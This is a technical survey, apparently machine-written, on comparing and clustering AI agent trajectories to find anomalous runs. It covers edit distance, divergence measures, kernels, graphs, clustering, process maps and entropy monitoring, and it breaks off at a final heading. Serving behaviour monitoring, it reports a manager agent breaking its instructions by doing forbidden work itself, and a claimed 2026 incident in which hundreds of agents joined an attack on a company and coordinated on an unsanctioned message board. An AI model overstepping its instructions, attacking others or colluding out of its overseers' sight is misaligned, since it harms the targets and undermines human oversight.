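Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of trajectories in two ways. Their sequential measure is one minus the normalised edit distance between action sequences, averaged over all pairs of runs and all T tasks. For a single task it is the same calculation as tool-sequence similarity. Their distributional measure ignores order and compares how often each type of action occurs:

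C_d = 1 − (2 / (T k(k − 1))) Σ_t Σ_{i<j} JSD(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where pᵢ gives the share of each action type in run i of task t. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the entropy H of the two runs' averaged shares with the average of their separate entropies:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2.

Measured in bits, it is 0 when two runs use every action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no action in common. The table also includes LRPM, a sequence not among the eight runs, in which the agent issues the refund before checking the policy.

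| Compared with run 1 (LPRM) | Edit distance | With refunds weighted 3 | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 6, LPPRM | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Run 7, LRM | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Run 8, LPRRM | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| LRPM | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

The missing policy check in run 7 stands out most under the divergence because a whole type of action is absent. But the divergence gives LRPM a distance of 0, even though LRPM checks the policy after paying, which defeats the purpose of the check.

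Rabanser and colleagues ran agents built on 15 models on τ-bench and GAIA, repeating each task five times. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it and warn that this may overstate how reliable agents are at higher temperatures. Distributional consistency was well above sequential consistency. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents with distributional scores from 0.82 to 0.89 and sequential scores from 0.70 to 0.79. Its *Consistency on GAIA* lists 12 agents with distributional scores from 0.66 to 0.83 and sequential scores from 0.49 to 0.73. Scores were higher on τ-bench, probably because its tools leave fewer ways to do a task.

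More capable agents didn't reliably have more consistent trajectories. On τ-bench, the most accurate agent (83.1%) also had the highest sequential score. On GAIA, the most accurate agent (74.7%) had the lowest sequential score, and the agent with the highest score solved 28.1% of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. They also point out that varied paths can help when an agent meets an unexpected obstacle.

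Raj and colleagues describe the gap between distributional and sequential consistency as "what but not when", meaning that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because the two measures are not on the same scale. In the eight refund runs, calls only go missing or occur twice and never change places, yet distributional consistency is 0.95 and sequential consistency is 0.85. Replacing each divergence with its square root, which Raj and colleagues call the Jensen–Shannon distance, lowers the distributional score to 0.85 and removes the gap.

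### The kernel method

Raj and colleagues also separate composition (which actions a run contains) from order, but they express both as kernels. A kernel is a similarity function k(τ, τ′) that behaves like an inner product, so every run becomes a point in a space with ordinary geometry. A group of runs then has an average point, even though nobody could average the trajectories themselves. The squared distance between the average points of two groups is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

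MMD² = E[k(τ, τ′)] + E[k(τ̃, τ̃′)] − 2E[k(τ, τ̃)],

where τ and τ′ are runs from the first group and τ̃ and τ̃′ are runs from the second. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the groups behave alike, the result is close to 0.

The kernel for composition is exp(−γ JSD), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls as the proportions of actions move apart. The obvious counterpart for order would be exp(−λd), with d the edit distance, but nobody has proved that this is always a valid kernel. With an invalid one, the squared distance between two groups could come out negative. Raj and colleagues therefore use the global alignment kernel. The edit distance keeps only the cheapest way of aligning two sequences, whereas this kernel adds up all of them:

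K(τ, τ′) = Σ_π exp(−λ c(π)),

where π is an alignment and c(π) is its cost in edits. Between runs 1 and 6, two alignments cost 1, because either of the policy checks in run 6 can be the extra one. All others cost at least 2 and add almost nothing when λ is large. Converting the sum back into a distance with −(1/λ) ln K gives 0.93 for λ = 10 and 0.99 for λ = 50, which approaches the edit distance of 1. As λ nears 0, every alignment counts equally and K depends only on the lengths of the sequences. A final step divides K by √(K(τ, τ) K(τ′, τ′)), so that every run has a similarity of 1 to itself.

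Raj and colleagues compared runs of an original task with runs of altered versions, so their scores mix ordinary variation between repeats with the effect of the alteration. One alteration moved the description of a software bug into an issue tracker that the agent had to query. For the agent framework OpenHands with the model Kimi-K2, composition consistency was 0.931 and ordering consistency, calculated from the normalised edit distance, was 0.549. Raj and colleagues conclude that the agent picked similar tools but used them in a different order.

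A low ordering score doesn't always mean that two runs took their steps in a different order. On their data-transformation tasks, Codex scored 0.96 to 0.98 for composition and 0.64 to 0.65 for order, but almost all of its actions had the same name. Sequences made of one repeated symbol can differ only in length, and two runs of 26 and 40 identical actions would have an ordering consistency of exactly 0.65. The ordering measure therefore also depends on composition and length, even though the composition measure ignores order. A more direct test is to look for two steps that occur in both runs in opposite order, which *Skill Transfer* treats as a separate type of difference.

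Raj and colleagues also tried weighting edits by their position, because agents can be expected to vary while gathering information, but differences near the end are more worrying. On the data tasks with shuffled column headers, giving late edits more weight raised the ordering score of Codex from 0.646 to 0.711 and lowered that of OpenHands from 0.431 to 0.377. The OpenHands runs shared their early exploration and diverged only when the agent began writing code that used the column names. Raj and colleagues explain that the Codex figure is partly an artefact. When all actions look the same, the alignment can place a deletion anywhere, and it placed 70.1% of the edits in the first fifth of the run, where they had the least weight. Edit positions are therefore informative only if the agent uses varied actions.

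### Text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. It can compare search queries or shell commands without first sorting them into categories. Whole runs are harder to compare because they have different numbers of steps. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) turns the action and result of each step into 768 numbers. It then summarises the run by the average and standard deviation across steps, plus the first, middle and last steps, because an average alone discards the order. Every run becomes 3,840 numbers, whatever its length. *Divergent Paths* (2026) instead keeps the embedded steps as a path. It leaves out the agent's written reasoning, which added no useful signal to the actions and observations.

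Averaging can hide a single bad step. If one step in 40 changes, the average moves by only a fortieth of the change. The standard deviation may not move much either, and the three individual steps help only if one of them is the step that changed.

A second problem is that embeddings may miss small differences that matter. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four similarity measures for discarding near-duplicate lines of reasoning during training. The embedding measure led to the lowest final accuracy, while edit distance and two other measures based on matching tokens did about equally well. The suggested explanation is that embedding models learn to separate topics and miss fine logical distinctions. The experiment used written reasoning, not tool calls, but the explanation would also apply to a refund of $40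 and one of $400, because both are about the same topic.

Embeddings are therefore safer as an addition to an exact comparison than as a replacement for it. *A Metric for Semantic Graph Matching of No-Code Workflows* (2026) combines the two, though it compares workflow designs instead of runs. Its metric has one term for the distance between embeddings and another for whether two elements are of the same type.

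### Comparing runs as graphs

A sequence puts calls in order even when the order doesn't matter. If an agent has to add two prices, it can look up either one first, but edit distance counts the swap as two edits. A graph can instead record which calls depend on which. Graph edit distance is the smallest total weight of the changes that turn one graph into another, and ordinary edit distance is the special case in which each graph is a single chain.

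*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs from ordinary logs. It connects two calls when the later one uses something the earlier one produced, such as a file name or a record number. A language model then proposes less obvious connections, and the system accepts only those consistent with the order of events. To compare several runs, it clusters similar calls by tool, inputs, outputs and place in the graph, merges each cluster into one node and counts how many runs contain each connection. Branches found in few runs may be unusual paths. In the refund example, the second refund would either form a branch that appears only in run 8 or show up as a count of two on the shared refund node.

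The refund call takes an order number and an amount, and neither comes from the policy check. A graph of data dependencies could therefore be the same for LPRM and LRPM, even though the company's policy requires the check to come first. Graphectory, a system described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), also draws edges for the order in time, so its graphs would differ for these two runs. Wu and colleagues call their work preliminary. They have not tuned the weights in their similarity score, and they have marked the correct dependencies by hand in only ten traces, for a total of 234 dependencies.

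Matching is harder when two agents have different tools. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people by using a language model to match the steps of their workflows, correcting the matches by hand, and reporting the percentage of steps that matched. Correcting matches by hand is a lot of work for a large set of runs, since even the eight refund runs have 28 pairs.

### Removing differences that mean nothing

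Before measuring distance, the analyst should remove differences unrelated to behaviour. Session numbers and temporary file names change with every run, so the analyst can replace them with placeholders numbered by first appearance, such as FILE_1 and FILE_2. Using the same placeholder for every file would hide a run that wrote its result to one file and read it back from another. Identifiers from the task should stay unchanged. Otherwise, a run that looked up, checked and refunded the same wrong order would match run 1 exactly.

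Dates need a common format, so that "2025-01-15" and "Jan 15, 2025" count as equal. If the runs took place on different days, the date of an appointment for "tomorrow" should be expressed as a number of days from the start of the run. Whether capital letters matter depends on the tool. "Alice" and "alice" are the same in many contact searches but not in a password.

Retries need the most care. A search that times out and then succeeds reflects the network more than the agent, so it makes sense to count the two calls as one. But a rule that merges all consecutive calls to the same tool would turn both LPPRM and LPRRM into LPRM. Tool-sequence similarity would rise from 0.85 to 0.94, and the double refund would no longer appear in the data. *CostBench* (2025), a benchmark of planning with tools, treats a repeated call as a failure if the first call had already succeeded. The analyst can use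 the same distinction here, merging a repeat after an error and keeping a repeat after a success.

Even that rule is unsafe for calls that change something. A refund request can time out after the payment has gone through, and then the retry pays the customer twice. For such calls, keeping every attempt in the sequence and checking the resulting state is better.

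## Clustering the runs and picking out the odd ones

The eight refund runs have 28 pairwise distances, few enough to read one by one. A hundred runs have 4,950, so an analyst needs a way to group similar runs and get a short list to read. The method that takes the least work doesn't use distances.

### Counting identical sequences

Process mining reconstructs how an organisation works from its computer logs. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives the field's usual definition of a log as a collection of traces that also records how often each trace occurs. Each distinct trace is a variant. The refund runs contain LPRM five times and LPPRM, LRM and LPRRM once each. The analyst reads one run of each variant, starting with the rarest.

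The only choice is which layer to compare, such as the decision, the sequence of tools or the set of tools, and it can completely change the result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) repeated 50 compliance cases with several models. The agent built on Sonnet reached the same decision every time in 41 cases, used the same sequence of tools in 22 and the same set of tools in all 50. With another model, GPT-OSS, the decision varied in three cases even though the tool sequence stayed the same, so counting sequences would miss the variation.

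Counting distinct sequences also doesn't show how much they differ. In Yagubyan's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.2 distinct sequences per ten runs and GPT-4o averaged 1.6, yet their tool-sequence similarity was almost the same (0.88 and 0.87).

With few runs, a variant that occurs once isn't necessarily rare. If it appears once in 5 runs, its true rate could be from 0.5% to 72%, at 95% confidence. For one in 10, the range is 0.3% to 45%, and for one in 100, it is 0.03% to 5.4%. More runs don't help if the sequences are long, because almost every run can be its own variant. Hospital logs have this problem too. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) found 884 variants in a log of about 1,750 visits, or about two visits per variant.

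### Average linkage and the cut

Hierarchical clustering can use the distances between runs to group nearly identical ones. Each run starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. Under average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of runs with one from each cluster. The analyst then chooses a cut, a distance above which merges don't count.

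With the unweighted edit distances, the refund runs merge like this:

| Average distance | Merge | Clusters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | runs 1 to 5 | {1–5}, {6}, {7}, {8} |
| 0.20 | runs 6 and 8 join | {1–6, 8}, {7} |
| 0.29 | run 7 joins | all eight together |

A cut at 0.15 gives a cluster of five and three singletons, so someone who reads only the small clusters will see all three unusual runs. A cut at 0.25 gives a cluster of seven and leaves run 7 alone. The double refund is now in the large cluster, and the same reader will find only the skipped policy check.

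Changing the cut can't fix this, because run 6, with its harmless second policy check, is exactly as far from the majority as run 8. Any cut that separates one also separates the other. The cut sets how large a difference must be to count, but the distance measure determines which kinds of difference are large. If refunds have a weight of 3, run 8 joins last, at a distance above 0.3, and a cut at 0.25 puts run 8, with its double refund, in a cluster by itself.

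It is therefore sensible to choose the cut by starting from a few pairs of runs that clearly do or don't belong together. Runs 1 and 6 belong together and runs 1 and 8 don't, so the cut should fall between those two distances. If it can't, the analyst needs a different distance measure. The cut also has to suit the length of the runs. With a cut of 0.15, a single edit separates two runs of up to six calls, while two runs of 40 calls can differ by five edits and still merge.

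Other linkage rules merge clusters at different distances. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest two runs, one from each cluster, and complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest two. Run 7 would join the others at 0.25 under single linkage and at 0.40 under complete linkage.

Single linkage can group unrelated things together when runs are varied. In *Global CoT Analysis*, Tyagi, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) generated up to 1,000 chains of reasoning for the same prompt and clustered the individual steps. Their original version merged any two steps that were similar enough, so a step could join a cluster by resembling just one member. Chains of such matches put entirely unrelated ideas in one huge cluster. They fixed this with complete linkage, which requires a step to be similar to every member of the cluster. They found that rule too strict for a later stage,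 where a language model judged whether to merge whole clusters, so there they required only most pairs to match.

Five runs have only ten pairwise distances, which the analyst can read directly without a tree. With 10 runs, the full list of merges fits on a page, and average linkage is probably the best default. Average linkage is still quick to compute with 100 runs, but the analyst should list the clusters at several cuts, because a single cut can hide a run, as happened with run 8.

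### k-medoids

The medoid of a group is the run with the smallest total distance to the others. In the refund example, runs 1 to 5 tie at 0.65, so any of them can be the medoid. The k-medoids method divides the runs into clusters, each with its own medoid. (Here k is the number of clusters, not the number of runs.) The algorithm picks one run per cluster as a medoid and assigns every other run to its nearest medoid. It then tries replacing medoids with other runs, keeps any change that reduces the total distance from runs to their medoids, and stops when no change helps.

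Each medoid is a real run, so the analyst can read it as an example of its cluster. The method also works with any distance, including edit distance. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and can do this by plotting the total distance against the number of clusters and looking for an elbow, the point after which adding clusters reduces the total distance only a little.

For the refund runs, the total distance is 0.65 with one cluster, 0.40 with two, 0.20 with three and 0 with four. Each extra cluster reduces it by about the same amount, so there is no elbow. With two clusters, run 7 gets its own. With three, the last medoid can be either run 6 or run 8 at the same total distance, so the algorithm's random starting point may determine whether the double refund gets its own cluster.

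With 5 or 10 runs, k-medoids mostly uses the extra clusters to isolate the most distant single runs, which helps find the odd ones. With 100 runs, it can instead divide the common behaviour more finely and leave an odd run in a large cluster. Giving one run at distance 0.25 its own medoid reduces the total distance by 0.25, but splitting off twenty runs that each lie 0.05 from their medoid can reduce it by 1.0. For large sets, k-medoids is therefore better for summarising what the agent usually does than for finding odd runs.

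### Density-based clustering

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) looks for crowded regions and doesn't have to assign every run to a cluster. *Heterogeneous Graph Importance Scoring and Clustering with Automated LLM-based Interpretation* (2026) lays out the procedure. The algorithm first finds each point's core distance, which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance between any two points a and b with the mutual reachability distance,

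d_mreach(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}.

This pushes isolated points further away, so they are less likely to bridge two crowded regions. Next, the algorithm connects all the points with the shortest possible set of links and builds a hierarchy from those links. It keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities and labels the remaining points as noise.

The analyst chooses m and the minimum cluster size. *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026) notes that the method labels more points as noise when m is larger. That paper studied radio bursts from space and set the minimum cluster size at 100. People normally use the method on data sets large enough for a minimum like that.

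Eight refund runs are too few for HDBSCAN. With m = 2 and a minimum cluster size of 3, runs 7, 6 and 8 drop out as the required density rises, and the five identical runs remain. But common implementations don't accept a single cluster unless the user allows it, so by default they would label all eight runs as noise. The five identical runs also have infinite density, because HDBSCAN measures density as one divided by distance. Adding a small constant to every distance avoids this.

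HDBSCAN is useless with 5 runs and fragile with 10. At 100 it becomes useful, especially for checking whether there are separate clusters at all. *Clustering without clusters* (2026) did this check on recordings of brain activity, trying minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data and noting the number of clusters and the share of points labeled as noise each time. If the agent has distinct strategies, several clusters should persist across a range of these sizes. If there is only one cluster, and it shrinks while the noise grows, the runs form a continuum and any division into clusters is arbitrary.

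The runs labelled as noise are the obvious ones to read, but they can contain groups of their own. In *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), a related algorithm, DBSCAN, labelled about a quarter of a student cohort as noise. Clustering those students again revealed at least two well-separated groups. Likewise, if three runs out of 100 issued a double refund and the minimum cluster size were 5, all three would be labelled as noise, and only a second clustering would show that they made the same mistake.

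Clusters can also contain members that don't fit, so *UniMem* (2026) filters out those whose similarity to the cluster's centre is more than half a standard deviation below the average. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, this removes about 31% of each cluster. That may be fine for cleaning training data, but it is far too many runs to read.

### k-means on embeddings

k-means needs coordinates, so the analyst first has to turn each run, or each part of it, into an embedding. The algorithm picks a number of starting centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes. The analyst chooses the number of clusters. The random starting centres can also affect the result. Every point gets a cluster, however poorly it fits. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using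 BERTopic* (2025) compared k-means with HDBSCAN on conversations with language models and chose HDBSCAN partly for this reason.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* describes an access-control agent instructed to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted". The developers asked it 100 times whether to admit a user called Trudy, who was authorised but not trusted, and expected it to refuse. Of the 100 runs, 98 were valid. The pipeline clustered the answers with k-means, using the elbow method to choose the number of clusters. It labelled one group of 58 answers "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted", and another group of 37 were refusals.

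The main problem was in the largest group, where the agent had interpreted the instructions in a way the developers hadn't intended, so reading only the three leftover answers would have missed it. *Semantic Feature Analysis* looks for such problems by breaking the answers down into features and training a decision tree to predict each answer's group from them. Here the most useful features were how the agent refused and how it stated the condition, which pointed to the ambiguous "and" in the instructions. A person or a language model then decides once which group is desirable, and the pipeline applies that judgement to every run in the group. This saves a lot of labelling, but one wrong decision could mislabel 58 runs.

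Clustering whole runs this way makes little sense with only 5 or 10 runs, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions. Clustering single steps provides many more points, since 100 runs of 40 steps yield 4,000. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that does this for millions of steps. A language model is needed only to name the clusters, which it does from a small sample. Each run then becomes a sequence of cluster labels, so the analyst can count variants and calculate edit distances even if the agent does everything through one general tool.

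These labels can mislead if the clusters are wrong, so Dar treats each cluster as provisional until it has been checked. The analyst reads steps near the centre of a cluster, steps at its edge and a varied selection from the rest. If the steps at the edge show a different activity from those at the centre, the cluster needs splitting. If the centres of two clusters have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more (1 means that they point in the same direction), the algorithm may have divided one activity between them. A cluster that holds a large share of all steps usually combines several behaviours. Dar suggests starting with 8 to 30 clusters and adjusting the number, but warns that long steps are hard to cluster, partly because they can contain code that has little to do with the behaviour of interest.

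### Scores for single runs

Clustering groups similar runs but doesn't rank them. To decide which runs to read first, the analyst needs an outlier score for each one. Three simple scores are the run's distance to the medoid of all runs, its mean distance to the m nearest runs, and the size of its cluster, where a smaller size means a more unusual run.

In the refund example, the distance to the medoid and the mean distance to the nearest runs are both 0.25 for run 7, 0.20 for runs 6 and 8, and 0 for the others. When scored by cluster size, all three unusual runs get a 1 if the cut is 0.15, but only run 7 does if the cut is 0.25.

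The scores give different results when the agent has more than one common way of doing the task. Suppose ten new runs consist of six normal refunds (LPRM), one double refund (LPRRM) and three in which the agent checks the policy and transfers the case to a human (LPT).

| Score | Each transfer | Double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the medoid | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mean distance to 2 nearest runs | 0 | 0.20 |
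| Mean distance to 5 nearest runs | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cluster size, cut at 0.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Cluster size, cut at 0.25 | 3 | 7 |

Ranking runs by their distance to the medoid puts the transfers, the agent's second strategy, at the top, because any run that doesn't follow the majority approach is far from the medoid. Ranking by distance to the two nearest runs puts the double refund first instead, because each transfer's two nearest runs are other transfers. With five neighbours, the transfers return to the top because each has fewer than five similar runs.

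The number of neighbours therefore sets how many runs must share a behaviour before it counts as normal. A low number finds isolated runs but misses a mistake that occurs in two runs, because each has the other as a close neighbour. With ten runs, two or three neighbours is a reasonable choice. It also helps to check each run's distance to the medoid, in case a small group of similar runs all went wrong.

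### Process maps

Process mining can also draw a map of which call follows which. R is followed by M in all eight refund runs, and the steps from L to P and from P to R each occur in seven. Three steps occur in only one run each: L straight to R (run 7), P to P (run 6) and R to R (run 8). The map is more informative than a distance because it shows what was unusual about each run, for example that the repeated call was a policy check in run 6 and a refund in run 8.

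Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied this to a calculator system made of three agents. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the work, a decomposer agent broke down expressions with parentheses, and a calculator agent used the arithmetic tools. They ran the system 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 and recorded each tool call with its time and the agent that made it. One method mapped the order and frequency of the calls, and another inferred which calls depended on which.

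The map showed a rare path on which the calculator used the tool for parentheses, even though the formula has none. The logs showed that the model had added parentheses around parts of the formula. More seriously, in most runs the manager did the arithmetic with the tools instead of delegating it, although its instructions forbade it from doing so. An outlier score would have flagged the minority of runs in which the manager behaved correctly. Fournier and colleagues found the violation because the map showed which agent made each call, which they could compare with the instructions. Explicitly giving the manager an empty list of tools did not fully stop the behaviour, but also rewriting the instructions did.

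To check whether each branch in the map was intended, a language model compared the branches with the agents' instructions and looked for text that would explain them. At one branch, either the calculator or the manager performed the addition after the division. The model found a rule about the order of operations, which explained why addition came next but not why the agent performing it varied, so someone still had to check the model's explanation.

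Only 122 of the 290 runs reached that branch, and the others provide no evidence about it. Fournier and colleagues calculate that more than 298 runs have to reach the branch to give a 95% chance of seeing an alternative that occurs in 1% of cases. If the same share of runs reached it, that would take about 700 runs in total.

A map can produce an outlier score as well. The analyst builds a process model from the common runs and replays each run on it, counting how often a call occurs when the model doesn't allow it and how many expected steps remain open at the end. The usual score is

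f = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p),

where p and c count the markers that the replay produces and consumes as it moves through the model, m counts the markers that were missing when a call needed them, and r counts those left over. If the model is simply L, P, R, M in that order, the common runs score 1, run 7 scores 0.75, and runs 6 and 8 both score 0.83. The harmless repeat and the double refund are tied again, because this score also counts every call equally.

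Many process-mining tools leave out rare paths to keep their maps readable. The emergency-department analysis used an algorithm chosen mainly because it can handle infrequent behaviour, since others would have drawn an unreadable map from the 884 variants. Someone looking for unusual runs should turn this filtering off or list the rare steps separately.

### Trajectory entropy over time

Trajectory entropy applies the entropy formula to whole sequences of actions instead of final answers. The refund runs have four distinct sequences, with shares of 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so their entropy is

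0.625 × 0.678 + 3 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.55 bits.

The entropy for eight runs is at most 3 bits. Grouping similar sequences before computing it lowers the value. With the cut at 0.25, seven runs fall in one cluster and one in another, so the entropy is 0.54 bits.

*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes tracking this entropy over time. An operator could repeat the same task ten times every night and plot the entropy. A sudden rise would suggest that something had changed, such as the model version or a tool, and that someone should read the new runs. Arigbabu treats entropy as something to monitor, not as a measure of quality.

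It helps to plot the entropy of outcomes as well. More varied trajectories may just mean that the agent has found other ways to do the task, but the change is more worrying if the outcomes also become more varied. In the refund example, seven runs leave the same database and run 8 leaves a different one, which gives an outcome entropy of 0.54 bits. Clustering the trajectories with a cut at 0.25 also gave 0.54 bits, but there the odd one out was run 7, so the operator can't tell from the entropy alone which run to read.

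The indicator also varies by chance. Suppose an agent follows its usual sequence 90% of the time. On about 35% of nights, all ten runs will be identical and the entropy will be 0. On about 26% of nights, at least two runs will deviate and the entropy will be 0.72 bits or more. An alert after one such night would be a false alarm. The number of runs must also stay the same from night to night, because the maximum entropy rises with it, to 6.64 bits for 100 runs.

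The evidence for the indicator is thin. Arigbabu tested it on synthetic traces from four agent designs, with six tasks and three runs of each. Trajectory entropy ranged from 0 for an agent that answers directly to 1.89 bits for one that can search and run code. Three runs of one task can give at most 1.58 bits, so the calculation must have pooled different tasks, and part of the entropy reflects differences between them. In a test with real models, two versions of an agent that plans courses of study both had a trajectory entropy of 0 because the shared log format reduced every run to the same five planning steps.

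Entropy can also serve as an indicator within a run. Lin and colleagues split the entropy of a trajectory into contributions from each step,

H(a₁:T, o₁:T | s₀) = Σₜ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)],

where hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before step t. One term is the uncertainty in the agent's next action, and the other is the uncertainty in what the tool returns. A rise in the tool term suggests a change in the environment. The sum still doesn't estimate the chance of success, because an agent may choose freely between equally good actions or be certain of a bad one.

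*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) measured entropy in the early, middle and late parts of agent traces from ten data sets. Entropy was lower at the end than at the beginning in eight of them, so agents usually narrow their behaviour as they go. These patterns predicted failure on some data sets but not on others. The AUROC was 0.73 for customer service in telecoms but 0.35 for airlines, and a score below 0.5 is worse than chance. An alert rule that works for one kind of task could therefore be misleading for another.

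### Signs that the clustering has failed

If every run is a singleton, the comparison is too fine. This is almost certain to happen when the analyst compares the exact wording of final messages, and it can also happen with long tool sequences. The analyst can fix it by giving different versions of the same action a common label. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this by having a language model read all the sessions, write a shared list of activities and label each turn from that list. If the labels are too coarse, every run looks the same, as happened with the course-planning agent.

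Clusters that only separate long runs from short ones are another bad sign. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 660 customer-service runs and found that the number of steps alone identified failures with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.640 for transcript length. On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before giving up, but on retail tasks the failing runs were slightly shorter.

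Task difficulty can also distort the link between length and failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 trajectories and found that the usual link reversed once they controlled for difficulty. Comparing runs of the same task avoids that problem, but length can still dominate the distances between runs.

To check for this, the analyst can plot the outlier scores against the number of calls. If the two rise together, the analyst can fit a regression that predicts each score from the logarithm of the run's length, then rank the runs by the part of the score the regression doesn't explain. Naagarajan and Streif applied this correction to a detector based on the model's internal activations, and its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so the detector was partly measuring length but also picked up something else. The uncorrected ranking is still worth keeping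 because some runs are long for a reason the analyst cares about, such as the agent getting stuck in a loop.

Clusters of embedded text can follow wording in the same way. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far each run's text was from the text of known successes. When they replaced the model that played the customer but kept the agent's decoding settings, the AUROC of this measure fell from 0.805 to 0.547, so much of its apparent success had depended on the customer model's wording. Reading a few runs from each cluster often reveals this problem. If the clusters differ in politeness or formatting but not in what the agent did, the analyst should remove the text or compare tool calls instead.

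Finally, the result shouldn't depend on the random seed. For k-means and k-medoids, the analyst can repeat the clustering with 20 seeds and count how often each run ends up in a small cluster. A run that ends up in one 19 times is much more worth reading than one that does so 6 times. Average linkage has no seed, but the analyst can do a similar check by leaving out one run at a time and clustering the rest. Few projects seem to do either check. *Semantic Feature Analysis* acknowledges that nobody has repeated its analysis on a resampled set of runs, so it is unknown whether the same features and rules would appear again.

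## Comparing one group of runs with another

Comparing sibling runs fails when most of them go wrong in the same way, because the bad runs then form the main cluster. Suppose an update makes the refund agent skip the policy check in eight of ten runs (LRM), while the other two still include it (LPRM). The medoid is then a run without the check, and the two correct runs get the highest outlier scores.

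In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests advanced AI models. Comparing these agents with one another would have made the attackers look normal because they were the majority. METR also found that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, so their runs weren't independent.

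Collecting more runs doesn't help, because the share of bad runs stays the same. The analyst needs a reference group, such as runs from before the update. If the refund agent skipped the check in one of ten runs before the update, the share of LRM has risen from 10% to 80%. The analyst should read the LRM runs first, even though LRM is now the typical sequence.

### Choosing a reference group

The choice of reference group determines what the comparison can find.

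| Reference group | What can stand out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the agent on the same tasks | Behaviour that came with the update | Faults that both versions share |
| Another model in the same scaffold | Habits of one model | A loophole that both models use |
| The same agent on other tasks | Reactions to something in these tasks, such as a faulty test | Habits that the agent has everywhere |

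In small groups, many differences are due to chance. If both versions of the refund agent skipped the check equally often, a gap at least as large as eight runs against one would occur less than 1% of the time. A gap at least as large as three against one would occur 58% of the time. An analyst who compares 20 harmless behaviours at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false alarm.

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the analyst can pool the runs, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and record the largest difference between the groups. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone produces. The method works for any measure of difference. If the runs cover several tasks, the analyst should shuffle them within each task. The analyst should also shuffle whole runs, because the actions within a run depend on one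 another.

### Hodoscope

Coding agents rarely produce matching sequences of actions, so counting the sequences is of little use. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of these agents action by action.

Hodoscope first splits every trajectory into actions, each a tool call and its result. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. The model has instructions to leave out the names of files, functions and libraries, and to mention if the action failed. A search for a function called "resolve" should become "Searched the codebase for a function definition", followed by a line on the purpose. Without this step, actions could end up close together because they came from the same software project.

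An embedding model then turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and the t-SNE algorithm uses them to place similar actions near each other on a flat map. To stop the largest group from dominating the layout, Hodoscope adds slightly shifted copies of the smaller groups' actions while it draws the map, then removes the copies.

Next, it estimates how densely each group covers each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averages the hills of each group. The density difference for group g at a point p is

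Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p),

where f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every other group h. If three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point, the difference for the first group is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group can't stand out just by having more actions.

When the user selects a group, regions where it is overrepresented appear in red and regions where it is underrepresented appear in blue. Clicking a point opens the summary and the original tool call. The user reads a few actions from each red region and decides whether the behaviour is a problem, since Hodoscope is designed to leave that judgement to people.

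It can also produce a reading list for each group. The list starts with the action at the highest density difference. After that, each new entry is the action with the highest value of

w(Δ_g) × (distance to the nearest action already on the list),

where the weight w rises with the density difference from 0 to 1. The distance term pushes near-duplicates down the list, so the reader soon gets to other kinds of behaviour.

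Hodoscope compares single actions, so it largely ignores their order, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence does. If the new version skips a policy check, its runs contain no such action to click on, but policy checks would turn red when the user selects the old version. It is therefore worth viewing the map with each version selected in turn.

### What the comparisons found

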